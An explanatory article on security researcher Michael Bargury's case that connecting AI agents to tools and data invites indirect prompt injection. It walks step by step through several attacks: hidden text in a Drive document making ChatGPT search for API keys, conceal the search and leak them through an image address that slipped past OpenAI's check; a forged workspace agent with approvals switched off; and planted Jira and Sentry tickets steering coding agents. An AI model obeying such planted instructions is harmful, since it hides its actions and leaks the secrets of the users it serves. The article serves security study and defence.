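# Michael Bargury on connectors, the Model Context Protocol and the risks of giving AI agents tools

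## Bargury's argument about connected agents

Michael Bargury is a security researcher and the co-founder and chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells software for keeping AI agents under control. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions through tools, such as searching files or sending requests to other programs. Bargury argues that each tool or data source a company connects to an agent gives attackers another way to steer the agent, and more to steal once they do. He has made this argument mostly in conference talks and on his blog, using attacks that his team demonstrated on products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Salesforce and on the coding agent Cursor.

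Zenity makes money when buyers share this worry. Bargury and Ben Kliger, its chief executive, both worked at Microsoft before they founded the company in 2021. Zenity's product monitors an agent's actions as they happen and can block or alter any that depart from the agent's purpose, as Gordon reported in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round* (2026). In its August 2026 funding announcement, Zenity (2026) advertised the attacks its researchers had found and told buyers that agents need "hard boundaries", Bargury's term for limits that ordinary software enforces regardless of what the model decides.

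His personal stake is large. On 3 December 2026 the US software company F5 said it would buy Zenity for about $700 million, according to Otto's *F5 to buy AI agent security firm Zenity for about $700 million* (2026); regulators have yet to approve the deal. Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) puts the price at $900 million and adds that each founder owns a tenth of the shares and will receive about $100 million in cash. EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) mentions extra equity meant to retain employees, which may explain part of the gap between the two figures. Bargury's stake is a reason to be careful about how he ranks the danger and which remedies he favours. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because OpenAI and Microsoft both paid bounties for the reports, according to Bargury's *Pwn the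 Enterprise* (2025), his summary of a talk at that year's Black Hat security conference.

### How an agent uses a file and a mailbox

In a harmless case, an employee asks an assistant to open the shared agenda for Thursday's meeting and find the emails about its first item. The model inside the assistant can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, which is a request to run one tool, in this case to open the file. Ordinary software runs the tool and adds the file's text to the model's input. The first item is an office move, so the model writes another tool call, a mailbox search for "office move", and composes its answer from the emails the search returns.

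The words "office move" came from the file, not the employee, so the file's text shaped a search of the employee's private mail, which in this case is what the employee wanted.

An assistant such as ChatGPT reaches files and mailboxes through connectors, which let it use a person's account in another service, such as Google Drive. Developers used to build each connector separately. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives them a common way to do it. Olvera (2025) writes in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* that Anthropic at first wanted MCP only to let its Claude desktop app use local files and simple tools. OpenAI then adopted the protocol, and Microsoft began building it into Windows. A proper system for checking who may access which account came only later. Anthropic has since donated MCP to the Agentic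 AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block under the Linux Foundation, according to a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to one service's data and actions. The name is misleading because users install most of these servers on their own computers, as Willison pointed out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025). The client that connects to the server is an application such as Cursor or Claude Desktop.

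The text ends up in the model's input whichever kind of link carries it. When the model in the example writes its mailbox search, that input is one long run of text containing the developer's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the employee's request and the whole agenda. Olvera calls this the context window, the system's working memory. The file has no separate channel for supplying only facts. Developers can mark where the request stops and the file starts, and can train the model to treat the two differently. But the marks are part of the same input, and whether the model follows them depends on its training.

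Someone outside the company could edit the agenda to add a line telling any AI system that processes it to search the mailbox for passwords. The model may treat that line as part of its task, even though the employee has done nothing different from before. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent follows them.

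Others share Bargury's concern. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) consider three adversaries: attackers who hide instructions in legitimate data, distributors of compromised servers, and agents that do harm unintentionally. The US National Security Agency, which has no product to sell, published security guidance on the protocol, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026. The NSA says much of the work of making MCP safe falls to the people who implement it, through careful coding, clearer specifications and validation tools. Its concern is broader than Bargury's, and good coding alone would not address his, because the agent in the example misbehaves even when the program that fetched the file has no bugs.

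### From a planted sentence to a tool call

Bargury's argument starts from the fact that outsiders can write some of what an agent reads. In Security Magazine's March 2025 podcast *Prioritizing security while adopting AI agents*, he observed that an outsider can send an employee an email or a Teams message, which then "ends up being internal data". A stranger's email sits in the same mailbox as one from the finance director, and a search can return both. If the calendar is connected, anyone who can send an invitation can also put text in front of the agent. So can anyone who emails a support address that turns incoming messages into Jira tickets, which is the route his team used to reach Cursor.

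Some agents are even easier to reach because companies let them deal directly with the public. Bargury's team found more than 3,500 such agents on the internet built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents.

Connections also let a successful attacker get more. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury explained why he thought matters had become worse since his talk the previous year: "We've got agents now! They can act!" He argued that agents can do more damage because they can act, and that their links to more company data also open new paths of attack. The team based one demonstration on a Microsoft-published example of the consultancy McKinsey using Copilot Studio for customer service. The hijacked agent gave up all the information available to it, including the entire database of customer records. Microsoft paid $8,000 for the report, and the team's injection stopped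 working.

The two effects matter most in combination. Even if a calendar contains nothing secret and only the owner can open a password vault, an agent with access to both gives a stranger a path to the passwords through a calendar invitation. Zenity describes a case in which an attacker could use a single malicious calendar invitation to hijack Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, and get into an unlocked vault of the password manager 1Password.

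"Each connection" is therefore a little too strong if it means that every connection does both kinds of harm. A link to a price list that only two trusted employees can edit gives outsiders almost no way in, and a link that can only fetch public weather reports exposes no secrets. The risk arises when an agent is connected both to a source that outsiders can write to and to something worth taking or changing, and each added connection makes that combination more likely.

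The agent's ordinary operation connects the two ends. The result of one tool call goes into the model's input, and the model takes it into account when choosing the next call, which runs with the user's access. The mail service treats a search for passwords on the employee's behalf like any other search from that account, because the employee is allowed to search for passwords. Access rights control whose data the agent may touch, but they were never meant to establish who originated the search. Otto quotes Kunal Anand, F5's chief product officer, making a similar point when F5 announced the purchase: "A perfectly valid request can still be the wrong action."

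### "Instructions are data"

Bargury thinks a defender cannot catch the moment at which a file's text turns into a command. He explained why in *Why Aren’t We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, a July 2025 essay on his blog that Zenity Labs, the company's research group, republished.

He starts from SQL injection, an attack on websites that was widespread in the 1990s. A vulnerable program inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database execute it. Programmers learned to find such flaws by tracing data through the code. They mark every place where a user's text enters (a source), every place where text reaches the database (a sink), and every function that makes text harmless (a sanitizer). An analysis tool then looks for any route from a source to a sink that avoids the sanitizers. For some systems, programmers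 can prove that no such route exists.

Bargury argues that nobody can draw that map for a language model. "LLMs mix and match data," he writes. "Instructions are data." For example, a log may show that an agent fetched a document and then searched the web, but not whether parts of the document went into the search terms or whether the model searched because of instructions in the document.

Bargury's "CANNOT know" goes a bit far, because there is sometimes evidence that a document influenced a tool call. If a file contains an odd string of characters and the next search contains the same string, the string almost certainly came from the file. An investigator could also run the task again without the document and compare the results. This gives some evidence of cause, but usually after the harm and never with certainty, since the same model may act differently from one run to the next. Bargury's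 claim holds up well if it is limited to what a security control can rely on just before a call runs. The model may have paraphrased or translated what it read, and a document can influence the decision to search even if none of its words appear in the query.

A defender who cannot trace influence can still treat everything the model does after reading an outsider's text as suspect. The problem is that this rule would stop the search for "office move" as well as the search for passwords. In both cases the agent did what a file suggested, and the only difference is whether the employee wanted it to.

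Bargury's team had encountered the problem in a real product a year earlier. To answer questions about a company, Microsoft Copilot retrieves relevant passages from the company's emails and documents and adds them to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. While preparing a talk for Black Hat in 2024, the team reverse-engineered Copilot and spent a long time investigating whether retrieved text could trigger a new tool call, such as a web search, and found that it could. A passage from a stranger's email could therefore start an action the user had not asked for, and a web search would send its search terms outside the company.

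The essay reports the finding in a few sentences and gives no figure for how often the attack worked. Bargury adds that Microsoft could have built the product differently, by having an agent that couldn't start a web search do the retrieval. The finding therefore shows that a large vendor shipped a vulnerable agent, not that every agent that reads documents must be vulnerable. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, he reported that the 2024 attacks still worked a year later. An email from outside, which the victim never touched, could make Copilot answer the request "summarize my emails" with a phishing link, though the victim still had to click it.

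### The exchange at OpenAI's conference

In May 2025 Bargury attended a security research conference held by OpenAI and later posted notes on the questions and answers as *OAI Q&A on Security From AI* (2025). An audience member recalled the speaker's statement that prompt injection was still a big problem and that even a 99.999% solution would not keep attackers out, then asked how people should think about deploying agents whose tools can do real harm. According to Bargury's notes, the answer was that people should not deploy such agents. The speaker also believed that some of OpenAI's research could solve prompt injection 100% of the time.

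A defence that stops 99.999% of attempts lets through one in 100,000. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99999^100,000). Real attempts are not independent, and this mostly helps the attacker, who can keep altering a message until one version works and then send that version to many people.

The speaker and Bargury mostly agreed about the present danger but differed on whether research would remove it. OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with the advice. In July 2025 it released an agent mode in which ChatGPT operates its own web browser. According to Bargury, Sam Altman, the chief executive, spent half of the launch post warning that the product was unsafe for sensitive uses.

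Bargury's notes are limited evidence of what was said in the exchange. He calls them an imperfect summary, written from memory more than 48 hours later, after a day on an aeroplane. He asked two of the questions himself but does not say which. He also does not name the person who answered, although a photo caption describes Altman thinking about a question.

Much of what Bargury has said about connected agents is scattered through talks and newsletters. He seems never to have written an essay devoted to MCP, which he mentions there as one more way of connecting an agent. His weblog needs to be read with care because he uses it to archive other people's articles, some of them about MCP, and puts short comments of his own between the passages he copies. For example, in his entry on an SC Media article, *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), the comparison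 of AI agents to toddlers comes from Wendy Nather of 1Password, and Bargury adds only that he likes it. The advice to "assume prompt injection" also comes from the article, and Bargury calls it a great takeaway. In the same entry he credits a colleague with the injection that worked on Cursor. His colleagues at Zenity Labs also wrote the technical reports on the attacks, which he summarises on stage and in his newsletter.

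## ChatGPT's connected apps: the Google Drive exploit and the forged agent

In June 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's business users connectors for Google Drive, Dropbox, Box, OneDrive and SharePoint. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Integrates with Dropbox, Google Drive for Business* (2025) gives the example of a financial analyst asking ChatGPT to pull data out of company reports. OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would see only documents it was authorized to view. Two months later, at Black Hat, Bargury and his colleague Tamir Ishay Sharbat presented an attack that used the Drive connector to steal from the person who had set it up. The attack ran with the victim's own access, so it did not break OpenAI's promise.

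### The theft in three stages

Sharbat wrote up the exploit in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. The attacker prepares a document containing a passage in white type one pixel high. A reader can't see the passage, but ChatGPT receives it with the rest of the text. The victim uploads the document and asks for a summary, as people often do with files they did not write. A malicious employee could plant the passage in every document they can access, then wait for a colleague to upload one.

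In the second stage, ChatGPT abandons the summary and searches the victim's Drive for API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to use a service, so someone who steals it can often use the service as the key's owner. The attacker writes the request as a plea from a developer with a deadline, because ChatGPT tends to resist direct requests for sensitive information. The attacker also tells ChatGPT not to mention the search.

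The keys reach the attacker through the web address of an image. ChatGPT can include images in its answers, and the victim's browser fetches each one from the address ChatGPT wrote. An address can carry extra text, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. ChatGPT writes the keys into the address of an image on a server whose log the attacker can read. As soon as the answer appears, the browser requests the image and sends the keys to that server.

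OpenAI already knew that data could be leaked this way. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it in 2023, as he recounts in *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* on his blog, Embrace The Red. That December, OpenAI added a check meant to stop ChatGPT from loading unsafe image addresses, though the macOS and iOS apps lacked it for a time. The check blocked Sharbat's first attempt, but he got past it by using a host that it allowed.

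According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, this method could extract only small amounts of data, not whole documents. That limit does little to protect API keys, which are short and may give access to far more data than an image address could carry.

### What the Drive connector added

Two of the attack's three stages, hiding instructions in an uploaded document and sending data out through an image address, were possible before the connector existed. But the attacker could steal only what ChatGPT had at hand, mainly the conversation, and had written the uploaded document themselves. Once the victim connected Google Drive, the same two techniques put every file ChatGPT could search there at risk. This is close to a controlled comparison, and it supports Bargury's claim that a connection gives a successful attacker more to take.

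An attacker can also deliver the file through the connector. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes a version in which the attacker shares the file with the victim, which requires only the victim's email address. If ChatGPT can read what others have shared with its user, a stranger can put text where ChatGPT can read it without persuading anyone to upload it. In that version, the attacker's text and the stolen data are both in Drive. Zenity Labs maintains that the attack would work on any other connected service, such as GitHub or SharePoint, although its demonstration used only Drive.

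Some of the harm did not depend on Drive's contents. In *Pwn the Enterprise*, Bargury claimed "full control" over the victim's ChatGPT in the current conversation and all later ones. The claim about later conversations relies on ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps between chats. In one demonstration, the team planted a false memory, and ChatGPT later recommended a malicious software library to a victim who had asked for code. Disconnecting Drive would not remove such a memory. Still, "full control" is a generous description of a few demonstrations that each produced a particular bad answer or action.

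### Is it really "zero-click"?

Zenity's publicity suggests that the attack requires nothing from the victim. *AgentFlayer*, Zenity's promotional page for the research, defines "0click" as "no user interaction" and describes the attacker reaching Google Drive "all without user input". The company's press release, *Zenity Labs Exposes Widespread AgentFlayer Vulnerabilities*, likewise describes attacks that need "zero interaction from users". The Jerusalem Post (2025) reported that the victim did not have to open a file or do anything deliberate.

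Sharbat's account does not support this. In it, the hidden text has no effect until the victim chooses a file, uploads it and types a request.

Bargury defines "0click" differently. He wrote in *Pwn the Enterprise* that a "1click" attack requires the user to take one ill-advised action, such as clicking a link, while in a "0click" attack the user has "nothing tangible they can do to protect themselves". By this definition, an attack can be 0click even if the victim takes several actions, as long as none of them is ill-advised.

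Whether it is foolish to upload a stranger's document is debatable. Companies have told employees for decades to be careful with attachments, and anyone who followed that advice strictly would have avoided the upload version of the attack. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, Radware, another security company, labelled a file-upload route "one-click" when it described a later attack on ChatGPT. But the victim would have trusted a file that looked normal, and careful reading would not have revealed white text on a white page.

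The shared-file version fits the label better, and it matches Bargury's statement that an attacker needs only an email address. However, SecurityWeek reports that ChatGPT acts only after the victim tells it to process the malicious file. According to The Decoder, the victim need not mention the file. With the document in Drive, a request to summarise a recent meeting could be enough to trigger the hidden instructions. No sensible precaution would prevent that, short of not using the connector. But ChatGPT would have to come across the planted file while answering an unrelated question, and Bargury gives no figure for how often this happens.

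"Zero-click" accurately describes how the data leaves, since the image loads with no action from the victim. Rehberger used the same word for the leak he reported in 2023. The label fits the whole attack only in Bargury's sense, and a reader who takes it in the sense used in Zenity's publicity will overestimate the attack. The difference matters less to a large company than to one careful person, because an attacker who shares a document with 500 employees needs only one of them to ask ChatGPT about it.

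### What OpenAI fixed

OpenAI paid a bounty of $1,111 for the report. Bargury gave the status of the flaw as "fixed (injection we used no longer works)", and the words in brackets are a much weaker claim than "fixed". They would be true if OpenAI had only trained the model to refuse that text or stopped trusting that image host, in which case new wording and a new host might still have worked. The Decoder also took the view that OpenAI had patched the specific flaw but the method remained possible.

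A similar attack followed within weeks. In September 2025, Zvika Babo of Radware reported ZombieAgent, a new injection technique that could make ChatGPT leak data from Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in mid-December.

OpenAI did more lasting work on preventing data from leaving ChatGPT. Rehberger dates a stronger version of the address check to around August 2025, and OpenAI explained its reasoning the following January in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). It argued that a list of trusted sites is not enough, partly because a link can begin at a reputable site and forward the visitor elsewhere. A very strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically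 only if OpenAI's web crawler, which has no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address in public. The rule also covers images. For any other address, ChatGPT must try a different site or warn the user.

An address containing a victim's API key will almost never have appeared on the public web, so it should fail this test no matter who hosts the image. The new rule therefore addresses the weakness that Sharbat exploited. It also avoids part of Bargury's objection that nobody can trace how a document influences a model, because the address can be checked before it is sent without establishing why the model wrote it.

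Rehberger calls the new check a significant improvement but not a complete solution, since an attacker may still be able to leak small pieces of information. He also points out that it does not stop the injection itself. OpenAI says the check guards only against leaks through web addresses and does not make a page's content trustworthy. An agent with permission to send email can leak data that way instead.

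By March 2026 OpenAI had moved some way towards Bargury's view. Its post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it also describes a 2025 attack that worked half the time in testing. It warns that filters built to spot malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks, and recommends designing agents so that a successful manipulation can do only limited damage. Bargury would probably agree with nearly all of that, but he has much less faith in the model's refusals, which OpenAI still treats as the first line of defence.

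OpenAI also offers an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that would have obstructed the Drive exploit at two points, because it limits or turns off both live connectors and images in answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most users do not need it. With the setting on, the analyst who wanted figures from company reports may no longer be able to get them through ChatGPT. Administrators can allow chosen apps, and chosen actions within them, which restores some of the usefulness and presumably some of the risk.

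For people who leave the setting off, OpenAI attaches warnings to certain features. In *Elevated Risk labels*, OpenAI acknowledges that some network-related capabilities bring risks, "especially prompt injections", that the industry has not fully addressed. Its standard warranties do not cover the labelled features. ChatGPT may also ask for approval before it reads from a connected app or acts in one, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Such approvals protect users only if an attacker cannot switch them off, and in June 2026 Zenity Labs reported a way to switch them off in another part of ChatGPT.

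### AgentForger

Workspace Agents are agents that a company's employees build inside ChatGPT for recurring jobs, such as sorting requests or preparing reports. They can use the employee's connected apps and run on a schedule. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* told users "You stay in control" and said they would decide which tools an agent had and when it needed permission. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that by default the agent asks before every action that changes something, such as sending an email, though its builder can choose "Never ask" for some apps.

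An employee normally creates one of these agents by describing it in a chat, then reviews the result and publishes it. Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* showed that a web link could contain the description, and that ChatGPT submitted it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could send an employee a link to the genuine chatgpt.com site, and one click would make ChatGPT start building the agent the attacker had described.

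In the demonstration, ChatGPT's agent builder attached the apps that the victim had already connected. It switched the approval setting for Outlook to "Never ask", published the agent and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the victim's mailbox for new instructions from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. The agent started running before the schedule began, because the builder's preview function runs a new agent on the user's real accounts.

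The victim had to be logged in, have access to Workspace Agents and have at least one app connected. At launch OpenAI left Workspace Agents off by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, which would have reduced the number of potential victims. In Bargury's terms this is a 1click attack, since he gives clicking a phishing link as an example of an ill-advised action.

Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 2* describes how, after the click, a single emailed order made the agent search Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook together. It returned the terms of a planned acquisition, a board presentation that mentioned job cuts, and a list of employees with their pay. Other orders made it collect passwords from Slack and send colleagues a Teams message, under the victim's name, that directed them to a fake login page. "The danger is aggregation," Zenity Labs wrote. The mailbox both held secrets and carried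 the attacker's orders to the agent.

In Zenity's press release of 23 July, *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), Bargury said, "This isn’t a forged request, it’s a forged insider." He said the attacker gets an autonomous agent with an employee's identity and access and "the guardrails off", and no longer has to break in to steal data. He called this an agent trust failure that "existing security controls were never built to see".

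But it was also a forged request. Cross-site request forgery is an old attack on websites in which a victim who is logged in to a site follows a link from elsewhere, the browser opens it under the victim's login, and the site carries out an action the victim never intended. Web developers have standard defences, such as checking that the request started on the site's own pages or asking the user to confirm it. OpenAI's builder lacked such protection. Bargury's remark about existing controls applies much better to what came afterwards, when an agent was reading files under an employee's legitimate account, than to the forged request that started the attack. The remark also describes the gap that Zenity's product is meant to fill.

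OpenAI received the report on 4 June 2026, accepted it the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. Nobody has found evidence that attackers used the flaw before then, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*. The Drive exploit is harder to fix because it relies on ChatGPT's ability to read documents, which OpenAI cannot remove.

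AgentForger's link contained instructions in ordinary language, as a prompt injection would. But in the Drive exploit ChatGPT treated text inside a document as a command, whereas here the website submitted the attacker's text as though the employee had typed it. A model that ignored every instruction hidden in a file could therefore still have built the agent. It could also have followed the orders that arrived later by email, which the agent followed because the attacker had written its instructions.

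AgentForger is therefore poor evidence for Bargury's claim that models cannot keep instructions and data apart, but much better evidence for his claim about reach. The flaw in the builder was an ordinary web bug, and it was dangerous because employees had already connected their mail, files and chats.

OpenAI's fix dealt with the link. Zenity Labs had named a second cause, that the text used to describe an agent could also change its approval settings. This matters because an approval step protects an employee from a hijacked agent only if the employee alone can turn it off. Zenity doesn't mention any change to this in its account of the fix.

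## Cursor and Jira: a support email that reaches a developer's secrets

Cursor is a coding agent that works inside a code editor on a developer's computer, where it can read files, run commands and use MCP servers, the programs that link an agent to outside services. Users can turn on a setting called auto-run, which lets Cursor do all this without asking for approval each time. Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs called auto-run a common choice because "approving every tool call is exhausting". On 1 August 2025 she published an attack that starts with an email to a company's support address and ends with Cursor sending out secrets from a developer's machine.

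### From the support desk to the developer's files

Many companies answer customers' emails in Zendesk and track programming work in Jira, where each bug or task has its own ticket. Some link the two, so that an email to the support address automatically becomes a Jira ticket. When a developer asks Cursor to handle that ticket, the Jira MCP server fetches it and Cursor adds its text to the model's input. If the email contained instructions to look for passwords or keys, the model may follow them, as ChatGPT did in the Google Drive exploit.

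Simakov describes two ways for the secret to reach the attacker. Cursor can put the secret in a web address on the attacker's server and request that address. It can also use the Jira server to post the secret as a comment on the ticket, and if the company syncs Jira and Zendesk in both directions, the comment may reach the attacker who sent the email. In that case, the same connection brings the attacker's instructions in and takes the secret out, without Cursor contacting an unfamiliar address.

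Simakov ran two tests. In one, the target was a login token stored in the repository, the folder that holds a project's code. Cursor found and leaked it. In the other, she put dummy Amazon Web Services credentials in a folder outside the repository. Cursor found those too and prepared a web request containing them, but the request did not run by itself because auto-run was off. Her account is inconsistent, since she first describes auto-run as on, then explains that she had turned it off for this test as a precaution. She is probably right that the credentials would have been sent with auto-run on, since the token was, but she did not show it.

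In both tests, Cursor refused direct requests for secrets but complied with reworded ones. Simakov gives no success rate, and Willison, in *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets*, writes only that Cursor will act on such instructions "at least some of the time". A low rate might be enough for an attacker, since sending another email takes almost no effort. But every failed attempt leaves a strange ticket in the company's records, and the attacker has to wait for a developer to give each ticket to Cursor.

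### Is every developer with the Jira server vulnerable?

Simakov's tests support a narrower claim than Bargury's in *Pwn the Enterprise*, which described the vulnerable group as "Any developer that uses Cursor with the Jira MCP server". An outsider's email can expose a secret only if the company turns support mail into Jira tickets and a developer asks Cursor to work on the resulting ticket. Cursor must also have access to a secret, and the model must follow the email's instructions. Either auto-run must be on or the developer must approve the call that sends the secret out.

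If a company keeps support mail out of Jira, a stranger can't use this route, but a contractor or a disgruntled colleague could still write the ticket. Bargury's sentence is true in the sense that every such developer depends on the good faith of everyone who can write to their Jira, but it could mislead readers into thinking that any stranger can steal any such developer's secrets.

Bargury also reported that his team searched Google and found hundreds of email addresses that automatically turn incoming messages into Jira tickets. An attacker could therefore easily find companies to try. The count does not show how many of those companies have developers who connect Cursor to Jira.

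He labelled the attack "0click", which he defines as one where the victim can do nothing tangible to protect themselves. The label fits less well here than it did for a file shared through Google Drive, because a developer could leave auto-run off. In the test with the Amazon credentials, that was enough to hold back the final request. In October 2025, a few months after the tests, Cursor told users that by default they had to approve each call to an MCP server, and that the default settings prevented arbitrary network requests. It advised against "Run Everything", which bypasses any limits the user has set. The likely victim is therefore someone who has loosened the defaults, but if Simakov is right about how common that is, it would be harsh to call it the victim's mistake.

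### Cursor's reply

Zenity Labs reported the attack on 27 June 2025, and the Cursor team replied three days later. The team called it "a known issue" and said MCP servers present a serious risk, especially those that connect to untrusted data sources. It recommended that users review each server before installing it, use only servers that access trusted content, and use a .cursorignore file to list what the agent should not read. Bargury says the ticket was closed.

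The reply is right that the danger is in the content, but a review before installation is a poor way to find it. A careful developer can check who published the Jira server, read its code and look at the permissions it requests. A well-made server from a reputable company would pass and then deliver a stranger's ticket word for word, because it is built to deliver tickets. Whether Jira contains strangers' text depends on how someone else set up Zendesk. The developer may not know that Zendesk is linked to Jira, and an administrator can add the link long after the review.

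If developers followed the advice strictly, they could not connect Cursor to Jira at any company whose customers can open tickets. They would face the same problem with GitHub wherever outsiders can post in a project. Simakov points out that another security company, Invariant Labs, had already shown how an agent's MCP connection to GitHub could leak data from private repositories.

The advice about .cursorignore is more practical, but the Cursor team recommended it only for sensitive information stored in a repository, and the Amazon credentials were somewhere else. Developers also have to know where their secrets are before they can list them, and many leaked secrets are ones somebody forgot about.

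### The "lethal trifecta"

Willison calls the Jira attack a classic case of the "lethal trifecta", his name for an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Cursor had access to the developer's files, read a stranger's ticket, and could send data out through web requests or Jira comments. Willison knows of no defence except removing one of the three. He read the Cursor team's reply as advice to remove untrusted content, which he considers "pretty difficult" because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model. The reply also mentioned .cursorignore, an attempt to reduce the private data, but he doesn't quote that part.

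Bargury's argument already covers Willison's first two conditions, but the third gives a defender another place to intervene. A coding agent needs access to the code, and a developer who connects Jira wants it to read tickets. The agent rarely needs to contact unfamiliar websites, so blocking them should interfere less with its work than cutting off the code or the tickets.

It would not stop every leak, because Cursor could still post the secret as a Jira comment. To prevent that, a company would have to make the Jira server read-only, but then developers could no longer ask Cursor to answer or close tickets, which is one of the reasons Simakov gives for connecting Cursor to Jira. The trifecta also describes only theft, and an agent that deletes files or runs an attacker's program can do harm without sending anything out.

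### What Simakov's five measures would stop

Simakov ends with five protective measures, which act at different points along the path from the email to the stolen secret.

To keep planted text from reaching the agent, she recommends that a company list all its MCP servers, approve only those from trusted sources, and check whether the data behind each one can come from outside the company. Tracing the data would reveal the link from Zendesk, which a review of the server alone would miss. The company would still have to decide how to handle that link, for example by keeping customer tickets away from agents.

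A .cursorignore file that excludes sensitive files takes effect later, when the agent is already looking for secrets. Simakov describes it as a best-effort control with no guarantees.

Her auto-run policy mainly protects against the last step, when the agent sends the secret out. She would have companies turn auto-run off by default, allow it only in approved environments, and keep strict lists of permitted and forbidden commands there. Turning it off would not have stopped the agent from searching for the secret, because Cursor let it read files without approval. Even strict lists offer limited protection. Cursor wrote in the same October 2025 guidance that it did not consider its list of allowed commands a security control, since an agent might find ways around it.

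Central monitoring of agents, including their settings, what they read and which tools they call, would stop the attack only if someone acted on an alert in time. Afterwards, it would help a security team identify which ticket caused the leak and which credentials to replace.

The remaining measure is to buy a security product that detects and prevents injections, unauthorised access to data, leaks and risky tool calls. Such a product could in principle stop the attack at any stage. Zenity sells products of this kind, and Simakov does not report testing one against her own tickets.

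### Tenet Security's fake error reports

Tenet Security, an Israeli startup, provided stronger evidence in June 2026 that the problem extends beyond Zenity's demonstrations. Tenet is not disinterested either, since its business, according to SecurityWeek, is protecting companies from rogue agents. Its *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps.

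A website that uses Sentry usually contains a public key, which anyone can copy from the page's code. The key lets its holder send error reports but not read them. Tenet's researchers used such keys to submit fake errors, each with a "Resolution" section formatted to look like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the open Sentry issues, the Sentry MCP server passed on the fake report with the real ones. The agent then ran the command in the fake report, which executed a software package of the attacker's choosing with all the developer's privileges.

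Tenet found 2,388 organisations exposed in this way and saw more than 100 agents act on the planted errors. It calls the testing controlled, but confirmed that agents had run its code at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives a success rate of 85% across the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

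The 85% is the success rate in Tenet's tests, not the share of the 2,388 organisations that an attacker could break into. Those organisations have usable public keys, but the attack works only where a developer also lets an agent read Sentry's reports. Bargury's hundreds of email addresses have the same limitation. Tenet's result still fills a gap in Simakov's report, which gives no success rate and covers only one agent. It also shows that the weakness remained common in coding agents almost a year after her tests.

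Tenet told Sentry about the attack on 3 June. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one string. Sentry has a point, because it has to accept reports from programs running in strangers' browsers, and an error message can contain almost any text. But the Cursor team had told users to avoid servers that carry untrusted content, and Sentry did not promise to make its content trustworthy, so the developer who connected the two is left to deal with the problem.

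In August Tenet extended the method to two more services, as Coker (2026) reported in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. The internet company Cloudflare runs a firewall that copies each blocked request into a log word for word, so an attacker can plant instructions by sending a request that the firewall will reject. When an analyst asks an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent reads those instructions and can then redirect the web and email traffic of the analyst's company to the attacker. This worked in nine out of ten attempts against Claude Code, on the setup that Cloudflare recommends. With the monitoring service Datadog, Tenet used public keys to plant a false urgent alert, and it found more than 2,700 such keys.

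Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable seems to rest on how many of them use these services (42% for Cloudflare and 48% for Datadog). Using a service is a much looser test than having an agent that can both read the logs and change the settings. Tenet's explanation of the cause is more careful. Coker reports that the researchers blame any setup in which one agent both takes in text from outsiders and can act on instructions in it. That description also fits the Jira case, and it covers sabotage as well as theft.

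### Cursor's approval settings since 2025

Tenet advises companies to have a person approve every command an agent wants to run, but Cursor has moved away from this. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the company retired its "Ask Every Time" setting on 22 May 2026, although users can still get the same effect by choosing a list of allowed actions and leaving it empty. A week later it introduced Auto-review as the recommended default. In this mode, calls on the user's list run immediately. Other terminal commands run, where possible, in a sandbox that limits the files and network addresses they can reach. A small language model, called the classifier, evaluates the remaining calls, including those to MCP servers. Cursor's *Agent Security* still states that each MCP call needs individual approval, which does not match how Auto-review works.

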